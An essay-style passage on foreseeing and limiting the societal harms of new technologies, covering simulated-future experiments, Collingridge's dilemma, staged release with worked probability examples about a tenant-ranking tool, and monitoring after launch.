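In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, published in *Nature*, the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose controlled experiments in which participants use a simulated version of a future technology, so that researchers can observe how people behave with it before it exists. They imagine such an experiment on social media before it was invented. It might have shown participants comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, or focusing on whatever outraged them, which would have warned designers.

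Some researchers already simulate situations that future technology might create and study how people respond. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Earlier studies had found that people wanted such cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. Other researchers have secretly controlled a robot "boss" to see whether people would obey it. The simulations range from written descriptions to virtual reality and, more expensively, a mock Mars base.

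Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that predictions could fail because people today may not behave as future users will, society may change in the meantime, or the technology may turn out differently. For example, about 20 years ago, researchers asked the public how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind. Nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction, so the answers were of little use.

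They therefore advise researchers to choose technologies that have at least a small working prototype, that will change society moderately, and whose effects appear during an experiment. For example, researchers could test whether an automated lie detector makes people quicker to accuse one another. They could also find out which traits parents would select in an embryo, but would have difficulty showing how stigma against the other traits might grow over the years.

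That advice is sensible, but it excludes much of what makes a consequence societal. A short laboratory experiment with a mock social network might have revealed envy and outrage among its users, but not how ten years of outrage would affect an election. The proposal's evidence of success also mostly concerns influence. The work on driverless cars informed policy recommendations and some legislation, but that doesn't show that its predictions of behaviour were right. The experiments do at least produce numbers that researchers can later compare with real behaviour.

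### The case against early prediction

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that early prediction is mostly guesswork. Collingridge's dilemma is that by the time a technology's effects are understood, the technology is hard to change. He wrote that social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) quotes this as a challenge to impact statements, and cites critics who doubt that responsible innovation is possible at all.

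They argue that a technology's effects depend on choices nobody has made yet. Users find new purposes for it, competitors copy it, legislators restrict it, and other inventors build on it. Some of these people will also respond to the forecast.

Bliss and colleagues give the example of MS-DOS, the operating system of the IBM PC. Its designers built it in the early 1980s for a single user on an isolated machine. Once people connected their computers to networks, its risks changed completely and it was no longer suitable. In the sceptics' view, the designers could hardly have assessed the dangers of a use that barely existed.

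But a 1972 technical report for the US Air Force had identified the general problem, warning that no simple measure could later secure a system whose designers hadn't planned for security at the start. Designers could act on this warning without foreseeing the internet. The sceptics' argument is strong against detailed forecasts of a distant society, but much weaker against the claim that an unprotected shared computer will attract intruders.

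Many harms follow familiar patterns. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that uses this regularity by ranking past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing features match those of a planned product. Andrews cautions that an argument from analogy is only as good as the similarities it relies on. For example, medical researchers test drugs on mice because mice resemble people in relevant ways, but they then test the drugs on people because the resemblance is incomplete.

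Twelve reports of unfair hiring tools could come from 15 tools or from 15,000, so a team can use past reports to list possible harms much more easily than to estimate how likely those harms are.

Another reply to the sceptics is that a team can prepare for a harm without predicting it. Bliss and colleagues recommend that software collect personal data only from users who opt in. If thieves later break into the database, they will find less to steal, however they got in. This approach works well when the precaution is cheap and helps against many dangers. But before managers pay for an expensive precaution against one particular harm, they will want to know how likely that harm is, so the team will still have to make a prediction.

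### Releasing a system in stages

Collingridge proposed keeping technology correctable, and staged release is one way to do this. The developer gives the system to a small group, measures what happens and expands access only if the results stay within limits set beforehand. Andrews observes that society often tries to catch adverse effects after an innovation is introduced but before it spreads widely. With staged release, the developer plans to do this from the start.

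The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm. Suppose the tenant-ranking tool confuses one applicant in 2,000 with someone a landlord has evicted. A trial with 500 applicants has only a 22 per cent chance of including such a case (1 − (1,999/2,000)⁵⁰⁰). For a 95 per cent chance, the trial needs about 6,000 applicants. In general, if a harm affects one person in n, a trial needs about 3n people to have a 95 per cent chance of including a case.

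The developer should also choose the first users at random where it can. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) notes that impact assessments made after deployment usually rely on observations of long, complicated processes, which rarely prove what caused what. If the developer draws lots to decide which of 40 towns get the tool first, it can compare those towns with the ones still waiting. This comparison provides some of the evidence needed to meet Merton's strict definition of a consequence.

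Staged release reveals a harm too late if the harm appears only after most people have adopted the system. Suppose a screening tool gives a tenant a low score, and she applies for ten flats. Landlords who use the tool always reject her, and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of accepting her.

| Share of landlords using the tool | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
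| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 82% |

A trial with a tenth of landlords would show a rise of three percentage points, which the developer could easily overlook or dismiss. By the time the harm is obvious, most landlords have stopped checking references themselves, and letting agents have built their own software around the score. The score is then hard to change, as Collingridge's dilemma describes, even if the early stages were careful. However, the developer could have worked out the table before launch using only a guess about how landlords would behave.

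Some releases can't be reversed at any stage. For example, once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring means continuing to measure a system's effects once it is in general use. The team needs a figure from before the launch to compare with, a limit that will trigger action, and a named person with the power to act. The school might record attendance at the homework club for a year before it introduces the chatbot, then agree to suspend evening access if attendance falls by a third.

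It should also ask outsiders who see the effects. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* suggests surveying or interviewing groups that may witness changes across a whole system. For the tenant-ranking tool, these could be homeless shelter staff, who would meet applicants rejected by landlords across the city.

Monitoring comes too late for harms that nobody can undo, such as a death or a childhood spent in temporary housing. It also fails when a system spreads faster than people can respond. If the number of users doubles every three months and it takes a year to notice a harm, agree on its cause and change the system, 16 times as many people will be using it by then. A team can shorten the delay by preparing the remedy in advance, or slow the growth until the first results arrive.

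Persuading somebody to act is often the slowest part. Courts usually require evidence of harm, and Andrews points out that legislators generally don't take up a problem until it has headlines and organised supporters. He also gives the best argument for waiting, which is that a response based on evidence is less likely to waste money on trivial worries. But evidence does not guarantee a response. In the study of filings, companies had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before 1,049 of the incidents. They disclosed it in the next filing, or reported the incident, in only 99 of those cases (9 per cent). Robodebt also continued despite years of complaints.

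Publishing the results may help. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI providers likewise reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit published them. In both cases, someone had already decided what to measure. If the developer of the tenant-ranking tool counts only landlords' complaints, it will not hear from the woman whom ten landlords turned down.
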